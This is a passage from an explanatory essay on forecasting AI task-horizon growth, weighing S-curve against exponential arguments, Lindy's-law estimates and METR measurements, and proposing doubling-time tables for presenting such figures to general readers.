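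*Empiricists vs. Extrapolators* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) called the paper an example of "exponential blindness". According to the essay, the paper was effectively debunked the day it appeared, when OpenAI and Anthropic released models that continued the exponential trend. A rough calculation partly supports this. An S-curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point, and the best models of mid-2025 had horizons of around two hours, so the fitted curve implies a limit of about four hours. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that the 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. This refutes that particular S-curve, but not the claim that growth will eventually flatten.

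Scott Alexander responded to the broader argument in 2026 in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (sigmoids are S-curves). He agrees that no process can grow forever, but objects that people keep placing the turning point at the moment they make the forecast. United Nations projections repeatedly showed falling birth rates leveling off too soon, and energy forecasters repeatedly expected solar power to stop growing. Alexander also describes a trend that did flatten, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engines and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h.

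He thinks that a forecaster should ideally understand what drives a trend. Someone who doesn't should fall back on Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will last about as long again as it has lasted already. If a trend is $T$ years old, one version of the rule puts the chance that it ends within the next $s$ years at

$$\frac{s}{T+s}$$

Alexander dates the current era of AI to 2019, which makes the trend seven years old and gives a 22% chance that it ends within two years. Counting from 2024, when the doubling time became much shorter, makes the trend only two years old, and the same formula gives 50%. A forecaster who knows nothing else could then reasonably expect growth to continue but at a slower rate, such as a doubling every seven months.

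Alexander's reply therefore works against people who assume growth will flatten soon because it must flatten eventually. It doesn't rebut a forecaster who names a specific bottleneck, such as chips, energy, data or the time experiments take, and estimates when it will limit growth.

The Decoder reports that Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. This is weak evidence, since an S-curve would look much the same early on. METR looked directly for bottlenecks and found no sign of a major one in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about them several times during its assessment and has little confidence in this conclusion.

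### Presenting AI progress differently

Some remedies that improved answers about epidemics and savings could also be used in reports on AI, though apparently no one has tested them with AI figures. The most promising are giving doubling times and giving the expected time to reach a threshold, which had the largest effects on the Swiss students. A report might give the current horizon, 16 hours, and the time until it reaches 160 hours, about a month of full-time work, at several growth rates.

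| Assumed doubling time | Time from 16 to 160 hours |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 10 months |
| 4 months | 13 months |
| 7 months | 23 months |

Readers could see how much depends on the assumed rate without having to compound anything. Listing the horizon at each doubling (32, 64 and 128 hours) might help, as the intermediate steps did in Lammers and colleagues' experiment. The report would need to label these figures as conditional on continued growth, as with infection numbers, and to mention METR's measuring limit of 16 hours.

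General readers often misread logarithmic graphs, so a table of past values would be safer. The table could list the last few doubling times next to the horizons, because a single doubling time suggests that the growth rate is constant. A reader who saw that the last three doublings had taken seven, five and four months would have a reason to ask whether the next might take three.
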